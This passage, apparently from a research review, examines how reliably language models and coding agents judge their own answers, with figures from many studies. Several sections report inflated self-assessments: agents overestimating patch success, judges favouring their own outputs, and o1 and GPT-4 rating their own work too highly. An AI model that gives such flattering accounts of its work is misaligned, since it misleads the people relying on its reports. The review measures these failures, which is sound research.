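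Choosing among a model's answers affects its score only on questions where some of the answers are right and others are wrong. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time. A random pick scores 75 on average and a perfect choice scores 80. A model that chose correctly on 7 of the 10 mixed questions would score 77, which is only two points higher than random but 40% of the possible gain. Small differences like those in the table could therefore hide a useful ability to judge. Jiang and colleagues also made mixed questions rarer by keeping the randomness fairly low.

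The significance tests also start from the assumption that choosing doesn't help and, as with J, failing to reject that assumption doesn't show that it is true. Jiang and colleagues note that four of the strongest models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and two versions of LLaMA-3 70B) improved on nearly every task. Of their 15 differences, 14 were positive, which would be very unlikely if choosing had no effect. The 15 results aren't independent, and one may be a copying error, because the two LLaMA-3 models have identical scores on TriviaQA. Still, the pattern suggests that the strongest models of the time had a small but real ability to choose better answers.

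The two studies are therefore compatible. A model may be able to predict which questions it tends to get right, which is enough to explain Kadavath and colleagues' result, and still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one question.

Since 2024, many models have started writing out long reasoning before they reply, which lets them work through a problem again during the check. The 14 models that Jiang and colleagues tested came before this change, so the results can't show how much this reasoning helps.

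### The same model at 0.51 and 0.81

A near-chance result may come from how the model was asked. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) gave models a table and a question about it, such as how many athletes competed in an event. Of the questions, 2,000 came from WikiTableQuestions, which uses Wikipedia tables, and 836 came from the harder TableBench. In one set-up, the model stated its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. In another, which Voss calls P(True), the model answered, then judged in a separate turn whether the answer was correct.

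The table shows the AUROC for each combination that Voss tested.

| Model | WikiTableQuestions: stated percentage | WikiTableQuestions: P(True) | TableBench: stated percentage | TableBench: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 | 0.507 | 0.756 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.543 | – | 0.675 | 0.623 |
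| GPT-4o | 0.522 | – | 0.723 | 0.768 |

On WikiTableQuestions, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 for all three models tested, and Voss concludes that it "fails consistently". But on the same questions, Gemini's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.812. Someone who had tried only P(True) would have concluded that Gemini can't judge its own answers to table questions.

The two Gemini figures come from separate runs, and Gemini got 74.5% of the questions right in the P(True) run but only 65.5% in the other. This could exaggerate the contrast if the extra mistakes were easy to spot. Suppose the 690 mistakes in the other run included all those in the P(True) run plus 180 more, and that Gemini had given those 180 its lowest percentages. The AUROC for the remaining 510 would still have to be about 0.75 to produce the overall 0.812, so most of the gap must have another cause.

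A technical fault may explain Gemini's low P(True). Its average was 0.511, which is 0.234 below its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.240. The gap and the ECE can only be this close if P(True) was hardly ever higher than the accuracy, so almost no answer had a P(True) above 0.9. That is odd for a model that gave 89% on average when asked for a percentage. The software may have entered 0.5 whenever it couldn't read a probability from the reply. This is a guess, but counting the unreadable replies would show whether it is right.

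No single way of asking was best for every model. On TableBench, GPT-4o did better with P(True) than with percentages, while Gemini's P(True) was worse than chance. So a claim that a model's self-evaluation carries no information is convincing only if the researcher tried several ways of asking.

For some models, the null result on WikiTableQuestions does look real. GPT-4o was right 76.2% of the time but stated 99.5% confidence on average, which left almost no room to show lower confidence in doubtful answers. Llama's percentages were similar. Voss found that combining them with table size, column types and question complexity raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.619. Since the percentages alone were close to chance, nearly all of the combined ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from features that can be measured without looking at the answer.

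Voss also presented each table in four file formats and counted how often the model's answers agreed. On WikiTableQuestions, this agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78, well above the AUROC of the stated percentages for every model except Gemini. As with other agreement measures, part of this may reflect how hard the question is.

Calibration was worse on TableBench, the much harder of the two benchmarks, but discrimination was better. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 36%, and its stated confidence didn't fall nearly enough to match, so its ECE rose from 0.234 to 0.594. Yet its AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.723. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 show the same pattern. Part of the rise in AUROC may come from pooling different tasks, since TableBench includes fact checking, numerical reasoning and data analysis.

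### Five small open models

Phalod shows how much the result can depend on the model and the questions when the way of asking barely changes. It tests five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, using two wordings of the self-check. The two Qwen results given earlier, on how much the baseline and the wording matter, come from this study.

Phalod computed the probability each model gave to each option's text, averaged over the text's length, and took the most probable option as the model's answer instead of having the model write one. The model then judged that option. The table gives accuracy and AUROC with the default wording. "Average" and "sum" are the two baselines that use the answer's probability.

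| Test and model | Accuracy | Average | Sum | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: Qwen 7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge: Qwen 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| ARC-Challenge: Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge: TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| ARC-Challenge: DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen 7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
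| TruthfulQA: Qwen 1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama 1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, three of the five models judged their answers well. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model judged theirs at close to chance, but their accuracy on the questions was also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that is guessing has little basis for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so these two results don't show that a model can answer well and still judge its answers badly.

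TruthfulQA provides better evidence that self-checks can fail. The DeepSeek model got 40% of the questions right. The average probability of its answer had an AUROC of 0.614, while its self-check had an AUROC of 0.494, so the probabilities contained some information about correctness that the self-check missed. With the other wording, the self-check reached 0.524.

TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is well below chance (0.5). The other wording gave almost the same result, 0.372, so the wording alone doesn't explain the low score. A model that had learned common misconceptions would also score below chance on TruthfulQA. On ARC-Challenge, the same model scored slightly above 0.5.

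Phalod also measured how well the self-check would work as a filter. On ARC-Challenge, keeping only the half of the answers that Qwen 7B was most confident about reduced its error rate from 40% to 12%. With an error limit of 10%, a developer could keep 46% of the answers with the self-check and 33% with the summed probability, which requires no extra computation.

On TruthfulQA, the same model's self-check was almost useless for this purpose. Even with a 20% limit on errors, a developer could keep fewer than 1% of the answers using the self-check, compared with 35% using the summed probability. A strict filter depends on the highest-ranked answers, and too many of those were wrong. The self-check's AUROC of 0.667 doesn't reveal this problem because AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers.

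Qwen 7B's self-check was also poorly calibrated on ARC-Challenge, even though it ranked the answers far better than the average-probability baseline. Its ECE was 0.239, worse than the baseline's 0.166.

We can infer little about frontier models from these figures. The Qwen results suggest that self-checks improve with size, since the AUROC on ARC-Challenge was 0.765 for the smaller model and 0.886 for the larger one. But Phalod warns against generalizing from two sizes of one family. The models also had to give their verdict in a single word, without any reasoning. This matters most for the DeepSeek model, whose original was trained to reason at length before answering, so its near-chance scores don't show how well it would judge its work if it could reason first.

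The contrast between the two tests may generalize better than the numbers. A model can catch a slip by redoing the work, but not a mistake that comes from a false belief. As models improve, their remaining mistakes could be mostly of either kind, and self-checks would be much more useful if most were slips. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but stresses that the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm it.

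### Self-knowledge after controlling for difficulty

Ackerman used the game described earlier, in which a model answers a question or passes it to a teammate, to test larger models without asking them for a confidence rating.

The game had a practice phase of 50 questions, which the model and its simulated teammate answered separately. The model learned how often the teammate was right, then chose whether to answer each new question or delegate it. Ackerman had already asked the model these new questions outside the game, and could check whether it tended to delegate the ones it had got wrong.

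It did, but only weakly, as the correlation reported earlier was at most about 0.3. If a model would get half the questions right and delegated half of them, a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a J of 0.3, or an AUROC of 0.65.

Delegating correlated more strongly with the model's own uncertainty than with whether its answer was correct. Ackerman measured this uncertainty outside the game, by how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers, and its correlation with delegating reached about 0.5. So the models do seem to act on an internal signal of uncertainty. The weaker correlation with correctness could be because they were sometimes certain but wrong.

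The game could underestimate a model's knowledge. Some models seemed biased against delegating, which Ackerman attributes to their training. The model also decides whether to delegate before writing an answer, so it can't check its working for mistakes. The game could also overestimate that knowledge, because the controls can't remove every visible sign of a question's difficulty, and some of the remaining correlation may come from those signs.

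Newer models tended to do better, and the trend was statistically significant. But the ability varied from one set of questions to another, and many models relied heavily on how hard a question looked.

A second game tested whether models can predict their own answers. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. A model that could work out its earlier answer would always switch. To allow for models that change their answers for no reason, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the earlier answer had simply been lost.

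Most models switched somewhat more often when told they had been wrong, but for most of them simpler strategies, such as choosing more randomly, could explain this. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed all the checks on both sets of questions. Different models did well in this game than at delegating, which suggests that knowing what one would say and knowing whether it is right are separate skills.

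### When a model sees its weak answer next to a better one

Newer evidence is more favourable to self-evaluation. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason before answering can typically recognise their own poor answers.

The benchmark measures how well models can write from the viewpoint of the past. It has 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. In one question, the model has to say how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The reference answer is the passage the historian wrote.

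Models first wrote free-form answers. Another model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, then compared each answer with the original passage and, on the harder questions, with several deliberately inferior ones. On the scale used for the harder questions, authentic passages score 0.90 on average. Underwood and colleagues put the answers that scored below 0.5 among the wrong options of a multiple-choice question and gave that question to the model that had written them.

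*Chronologic* concludes that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues reported. But the models in Jiang and colleagues' test had to choose among their own answers, which were often all plausible and sometimes all wrong, whereas the weak answer in *Chronologic* appeared next to a better one.

A result from Jiang and colleagues points to the same explanation. When they replaced the wrong answers with ones that were easier to rule out, such as the correct answer to a different trivia question or a number 100 times too large, the models chose much better. So the models could follow the instructions and pick an option, but they struggled when the wrong answers were ones they had written themselves.

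Style may also have helped in *Chronologic*. The correct options came from books and newspapers of the period, while the model's answers were modern imitations. According to earlier work by the same group, people can tell the two apart when they see them side by side. A reasoning model may be able to do so too, and could then reject its own answer for sounding modern without noticing what is wrong with its content. That is a legitimate reason on this benchmark, where sounding right is part of the task, but recognising modern style wouldn't help a model check its answer to a physics problem.

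The *Chronologic* test puts the correct answer next to the model's own, but a developer who uses self-evaluation to filter answers doesn't have the correct answer. The test therefore measures what a model can do under favourable conditions. It also leaves out the model's good answers, so it can't measure how often the model would wrongly reject them.

### Are a model's own answers harder to judge?

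Kadavath and colleagues had each of their four models judge answers from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier for all four to judge. Larger models were also better at judging their own answers, even though those answers were more sophisticated.

A judge will look better when tested on a weaker model's output than on its own answers, because the weaker model's mistakes are easier to see. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes may lie close to the border of what it considers valid, which would make them hard for it to classify.

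A different model of the same strength might do no better, because a strong model's mistakes may be convincing to any judge. To tell whether this or self-judgement is the problem, one would need models of similar ability to judge both their own answers and each other's.

The same caution applies to the frontier models of 2026. Their results in the tests by Choi and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, are better than most self-check results. But they were judging answers they hadn't written, and in the Hossain test they could compare two answers side by side, which makes the task easier.

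### The results side by side

The values in this table use different measures. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for the correlations and the changes in accuracy.

| Study | Models | Task | How the model judged | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 4, up to 52 billion parameters | Trivia, arithmetic, mathematics, code, missing words | P(True) | Accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 | Well above overall accuracy for the largest model |
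| Kadavath and colleagues | 1, trained on trivia | Trivia; missing words | Prediction before answering | AUROC | 0.864; 0.606 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 14 | GSM8K | Choice among own answers | Change in accuracy against a random pick | −5.9 to +2.2 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | 14 | TriviaQA | Choice among own answers | Change in accuracy against a random pick | −16.9 to +3.2 points |
| Voss | 3 | WikiTableQuestions | P(True) | AUROC | 0.51 to 0.61 |
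| Voss | 5 | WikiTableQuestions | Stated percentage | AUROC | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Voss | 5 | TableBench | P(True) | AUROC | 0.42 to 0.77 |
| Voss | 5 | TableBench | Stated percentage | AUROC | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Phalod | 5, up to 8 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | P(True) | AUROC | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Phalod | 5, up to 8 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | P(True) | AUROC | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Ackerman | 17 | Science and factual questions | Answer or delegate | Correlation with correctness, difficulty controlled | At most about 0.3 |
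| Ackerman | 17 | Science and factual questions | Answer or delegate | Correlation with the model's uncertainty | At most about 0.5 |
| Underwood and colleagues | Reasoning models | Writing from a past viewpoint | Multiple choice that includes own weak answers | Rejection of own weak answers | Typically successful |

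## Self-assessment by agents and on open-ended work

A grader can quickly check against an answer key whether a model has named the right capital city. An agent that repairs software, however, may read dozens of files, run commands and edit several parts of a program before it produces anything to grade. If a task takes 50 steps and any wrong step ruins the result, an agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right will succeed only 36% of the time (0.98^50). Someone reviewing a failed attempt will see mostly sound work with one or two faults.

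Labels are also harder to obtain, because each one requires either a long run and a set of hidden tests or an expert's time. Hard tasks yield few correct outputs, which limits how precisely J and AUROC can be estimated. Experts also often disagree about the quality of essays and advice.

### Coding agents that estimate their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, built on the same model but running in a separate conversation, then estimated the probability of success.

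Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates in four ways:

- Before the work, the judge read the task and explored the code.
- During the work, it read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).
- In an adversarial version of the final review, it had to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

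The table gives the results before and after the work. Some of its averages are calculated from the reported gap between the estimate and the success rate.

| Model (true success rate) | Estimate | Average | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, adversarial | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
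| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, adversarial | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, adversarial | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All the estimates are far too high. Answering "50%" for every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than every score in the table.

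The ordinary reviews after the work also carried little information, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, but 100 tasks are too few to show that they carried none. The 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so either judge could be useless or moderately good. The three AUROCs average 0.55, with an interval of about 0.47 to 0.62 if we treat the models as independent. If a third of tasks succeed, a study would need roughly 1,250 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that a useless judge's AUROC is within 0.05 of chance.

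The judges could read the code but not run it, to keep them from seeing the test results. These figures therefore measure review by reading alone, whereas in practice coding agents often write and run their own tests. Running tests may not help much, though, because in *FeatureArc* an agent's success on its own tests was a poor predictor of its success on the hidden ones.

For all three models, the AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in the ordinary review afterwards, although no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from how hard the task is. In one case, a judge estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, which in fact failed, the judge raised its estimate to 82%.

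An estimate made before the work can only reflect the task, because there is no output to judge yet. Like any score based only on difficulty, it can help a developer decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which of several patches to accept.

### What the adversarial prompt changes

One task required a program for library records to return a new identifier. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields the program fetches, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer kept looking and found that a later function would drop the field. It gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct, and the patch failed.

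Across the three models, the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% with the ordinary review to 45% with the adversarial one. This drop alone doesn't show better judgement, because it concerns only the failures. A prompt that lowered every estimate by 30 points would also reduce the share, without helping to tell good patches from bad.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the estimates fell for successes and failures separately.

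| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

Under adversarial review, GPT lowered its estimates for successes and failures alike. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failures, which suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The adversarial review also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

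Fitting a curve that converts GPT's ordinary estimates into success rates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. The 0.01 is probably too low, because sampling error alone would give a perfect forecaster an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks. The fit and the test probably used the same tasks. The correction doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks, so GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58.

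### Doubts in the middle of a task

The estimates usually fell as the work went on. GPT's average estimate dropped from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters, which reduced its ECE from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both points. The estimates moved closer to the true success rate but were no better at separating attempts that would succeed from those that would fail.

Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, well below its true success rate of 27%. Yet when a Claude judge reviewed the finished patches, its average confidence was 61%. Claude's confidence fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so a developer who stopped Claude whenever its confidence collapsed would have lost successful work too.

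Kaddour and colleagues call these doubts uninformative, but Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point and stayed there. With only 22 successes, the margin of error is about 0.14, so the rise could be due to chance.

### Whether agents favour their own patches

On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

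Both judges therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT succeeded more often than Gemini in the main experiment, so some of that preference may be deserved. The judges could also have liked something about GPT's style, since their AUROCs ranged only from 0.39 to 0.57. Either explanation accounts for both results without self-preference. Gemini was also overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouring its own work can't be the cause of its overconfidence.

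### Judging single moves in games

*S3Gym*, the benchmark of text-based games from the first section, has models predict the reward for every move. Shi and colleagues collected 116,117 moves from seven models in seven games. They counted a prediction as agreeing with the game's reward if both were positive or neither was.

The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. J depends on how many moves earn a reward, which the agreement figures don't reveal. If p is that share,

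J = 1 − (missed rewards / p) − (false predictions / (1 − p))

where both error rates are shares of all moves. The largest value that J can take for any p is

1 − (√missed rewards + √false predictions)²

| Game | Agreement | Predicted a reward but got none | Got a reward without predicting it | Highest possible J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% | 0.05 |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% | 0.44 |
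| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
| Nullify | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 0.77 |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 0.81 |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 0.81 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 0.78 |

In the chess task, the models have to work out hidden rules of movement and predict where several pieces will end up. As a group, their judgements gave practically no useful information about which moves would earn a reward. Shi and colleagues point out that an answer can look complete while misplacing some of the pieces. The figures pool all seven models, so one of them may have judged better than the group.

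The high agreement in other games is harder to interpret because many moves earn no reward. If only 1% of Tetris moves earned a reward, the models would have a J of about 0.65, even though a judge that never predicted a reward would agree with the game more often. At other base rates, their J could be near zero or negative.

As the first section described, more accurate judging was hardly related to later improvement in play. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.010 between agreement and later improvement, calculated over blocks of three practice episodes. With up to 980 blocks, the 95% interval is roughly −0.07 to 0.05 if the blocks are independent.

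The correlation compares the accuracy of the judgements with later improvement, not the judgements with rewards, so it doesn't show that the judgements are uninformative. A judge that was right about every move would be equally accurate in every block, so its accuracy couldn't correlate with anything. Agreement also tends to be high in blocks where almost nothing earns a reward, and those blocks may offer little to learn from. These problems add to the noisy evaluations and overly general lessons discussed in the first section.

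Shi and colleagues cite a more direct test of agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The test replayed the agents' actions to find which steps had affected the outcome. Neither a judge's scores nor the agent's own confidence identified those steps better than chance.

Feedback on earlier attempts may help a model judge new actions. In *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model estimated the probability that each action would advance the task before the action was taken. After each run, a language model used hindsight to label each action as productive or unproductive. The judge could then consult similar past actions when assessing a new one.

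Zeng and colleagues tested this on web browsing, phone and command-line tasks, using three judges and separate, rule-based labels. Their method had the best or joint-best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all 12 combinations of benchmark and judge, and it cut ECE by up to 53.8% compared with the strongest training-free alternative. The AUROC result matters more for choosing actions, because lower confidence across the board couldn't have produced it.

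### Do models act on what they know about themselves?

Even an informative self-assessment helps only if the agent acts on it. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models two-part tasks, with each part from a different field, such as arithmetic or social reasoning. A model could answer a part itself, use a tool or ask for help. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy in eight fields, and generally counted a field as weak if the model's accuracy in it was below that model's own median.

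The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of parts in weak fields that a model answered itself and got wrong. The table shows this rate for all 16 models under four conditions. The other two columns cover 11 models, and the last of these is calculated from Wang's figures.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts passed to a tool or person | Accuracy on parts the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
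| No information | 60.0% | 10.2% | 36% |
| Model sees its own scores by field | 60.5% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Model sees the scores and is told to use them | 51.4% | 23.5% | 38% |
| An outside program decides | 14.3% | 54.3% | 46% |

Showing the models their scores made no significant difference. According to Wang's abstract, only the outside program worked, but telling the models to use the scores also lowered the failure rate by nine points, which was statistically significant. Accuracy on the parts the models kept barely changed, however, so they weren't very good at choosing which parts to keep.

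The large fall in the last row follows mostly from how Wang defined the measure. The confident failure rate counts only parts in weak fields that the model kept, and the program takes such parts away from the model. A program that took all of them away would score zero, however little it helped, and in one of Wang's analyses the program does score zero. Overall success is a better test, and it rose from 37% to 47% when the tools and people who took over were right about half the time.

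The size of the problem is also uncertain. Wang gives an average failure rate of 60.0% without information, but the rates listed for the 16 models average 65.5%, and the rate in a sensitivity analysis is 51.6% under what the paper calls the primary definition of a weak field.

Wang offers only weak evidence that models know their limits, which is half of the paper's conclusion that models know their limits but fail to act on them. Wang cites the "MIRROR gap" as evidence of partial self-knowledge. This gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. The calculation leaves out how much the model bets, so it can't show whether the model bets more on answers that are right. The gap is also an absolute difference, so it can't be negative.

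A better test is whether a model's different signs of doubt appear on the same questions. Wang compared how much a model bet and whether it declined to answer, chose an easier question, used tools or hedged. For the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between these signals ranged from −0.06 to 0.36 and was below 0.17 for seven of them. These models didn't show a consistent sense of which questions were hard for them.

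Wang's comparison of ways to route tasks supports the same conclusion. Passing on the 48.4% of parts with the lowest confidence removed 49.8% of the confident failures in weak fields, while choosing the same number at random would remove about 48.4%. Confidence did somewhat better when the models had no tools, where passing on 48.6% of the parts removed 56.0% of these failures. So at least part of the problem seems to be that the models don't know where they will fail.

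### Work without an answer key

For open-ended work, researchers compare the model's score with an expert's. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) studied comments on students' answers in a beginners' programming course. The students had explained in plain English what a piece of code does. A good comment had to help them improve without giving away the answer.

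OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, wrote one comment on each of 90 student answers, and nine teaching assistants together wrote three on each. Three of the researchers scored all 360 comments on five criteria without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them with the same written criteria. Each comment's total score ranged from 0 to 10.

Agreement, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.55 to 0.58 between pairs of researchers and 0.31 to 0.41 between o1 and each researcher. Scores from o1 therefore gave some information about quality, but they matched the researchers' scores less closely than those matched each other. The researchers had an advantage because they had discussed their disagreements in three practice rounds.

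The model also scored its own comments higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' comments lower. The researchers' scores for o1's comments were somewhat better on average (8.5, against 7.9 for the assistants'), so o1 exaggerated a real difference. This bias would mislead anyone using o1 to compare its own work with people's. o1 could still pick its own best comments if it overrated them all equally.

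It is unclear whether o1 can pick its own best comments, because the agreement figures cover all 360 comments and people wrote three quarters of them. The researchers also gave 79% of o1's comments at least 8 out of 10, which left little variation for a judge to detect. As models become more consistent, a low correlation between self-scores and expert scores may partly reflect a narrow range of quality.

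Chen and colleagues also summarise an earlier test that comes closer to self-evaluation. Stahl and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write feedback on school essays and then rate that feedback. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.37 with human annotators' ratings, and the highest, for overall helpfulness, was 0.61. The annotators rated only 24 texts, so the 95% interval around 0.37 is wide, from about −0.04 to 0.67, and includes zero.

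Sometimes self-scores are too uniform to be much use. Koutcheme and colleagues (2024, also summarised by Chen and colleagues) had GPT-4 judge programming feedback from several models. It accepted about 70% of GPT-3.5's comments and 99% of its own. If at least 10% of GPT-4's comments were faulty, rejecting 1% of its comments would catch at most a tenth of the faulty ones, so its J couldn't exceed 0.10.

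Disagreement among experts limits what any of these comparisons can show. In another study from the same review, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) had two people score 50 tutoring replies. Their scores correlated at only 0.15. If their errors were independent, each person's scores would correlate at √0.15, or about 0.39, with the quality that both were trying to measure. A perfect judge would therefore reach only 0.39 against either person. GPT-4o averaged 0.27, which looks respectable against a maximum of 0.39 rather than 1.

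More raters can raise this ceiling. If the correlation between any two raters is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between raters (r) is 0.56, which is about the agreement among Chen and colleagues' raters, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.79, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.89 with that average. If r is 0.15, it would take about 13 raters to reach a reliability of 0.7.

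## Why the information disappears and whether training restores it

Several of the judges described so far did little better than chance, but not always for the same reason, and the remedy depends on the reason. A stricter cut-off can fix a judge that accepts too much, but not one that can't identify the right answer. Researchers have documented four causes, each of which produces a different pattern in a labelled set.

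| Cause | What goes wrong | Pattern in a labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model can't recognise the right answer any better than it can produce it | J and AUROC are both low, especially on questions the model usually gets wrong |
| Acceptance bias | The judge accepts nearly everything | Sensitivity is high and specificity low, but AUROC may be well above 0.5 |
| Self-preference | The judge favours its own outputs | The judge accepts its own wrong outputs more often than other models' equally wrong ones |
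| Narrow range | The outputs hardly differ in quality | The correlation is low, and human experts also seem to agree poorly |

One judge can suffer from several of these at once.

### Missing knowledge

A model that takes Sydney for the capital of Australia will probably write "Sydney" and then mark it correct. Self-evaluation helps only if the model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it produces one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. For a model f that generates outputs and a model g that judges them,

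gap(f, g) = average quality of f's outputs after filtering by g − average quality before filtering

The filtering takes place among answers to the same question, so a judge that only recognises easy questions has a gap of zero. In self-evaluation, f and g are the same model. (The full definition also lets g give each output a weight instead of keeping or discarding it.)

If a share p of the answers to a question is correct and the judge gives yes/no verdicts, the definition reduces to

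gap = p × (1 − p) × J / share of answers accepted

Suppose 60% of the answers are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, so its J is 0.4. It accepts 74% of the answers, and 73% of those are correct, so the gap between the accepted answers and all answers is 13 percentage points. If J were 0, the gap would be 0 whatever share of the answers was correct.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the example, filtering raises accuracy by 13 of the 40 points available, so the relative gap is 0.32.

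In one study, models answered each question from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, 128 times and judged every answer once. The weakest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing from almost any judging method, although they did get some questions right. With some methods, the relative gain from judging grew steadily with the amount of computation used to pre-train the model, but the absolute gain did not. When one model judged another's answers, the gain was larger for more capable judges and smaller when the answering model was more capable. When a model judges its own answers, both abilities change together, so a better model doesn't necessarily gain more percentage points from checking its work.

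Most models also gained nothing on tasks that required recalling information, where a model can't check its answer by redoing the work. To study how the gap arises for facts, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They tracked separately whether the models could state each fact and verify it.

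All eight models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it, and in most of them the gap closed as training continued. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through the same stages on real data from 2002 to 2024. They could often both state and verify recent share prices and basketball scores, but never reached that stage for lottery numbers, which few pages mention.

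Self-checking should therefore help most with half-learned facts. If a fact is too rare, the judge lacks the information to check the answer, and if it is well known, there are few errors to catch. The experiments may overstate how well self-evaluation works, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers instead of using the model's own mistakes, which may be harder for it to reject.

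For self-improvement, Davidson and colleagues also define "generation-verification gap" as the accuracy of the model's verdicts minus the accuracy of its answers. A useless judge can have a large gap by this definition. If a model gets 10% of its answers right and rejects all of them, its verdicts are 90% accurate and its gap is 80 points, but its verdicts don't identify any of the correct answers.

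### Judging what one can't repair

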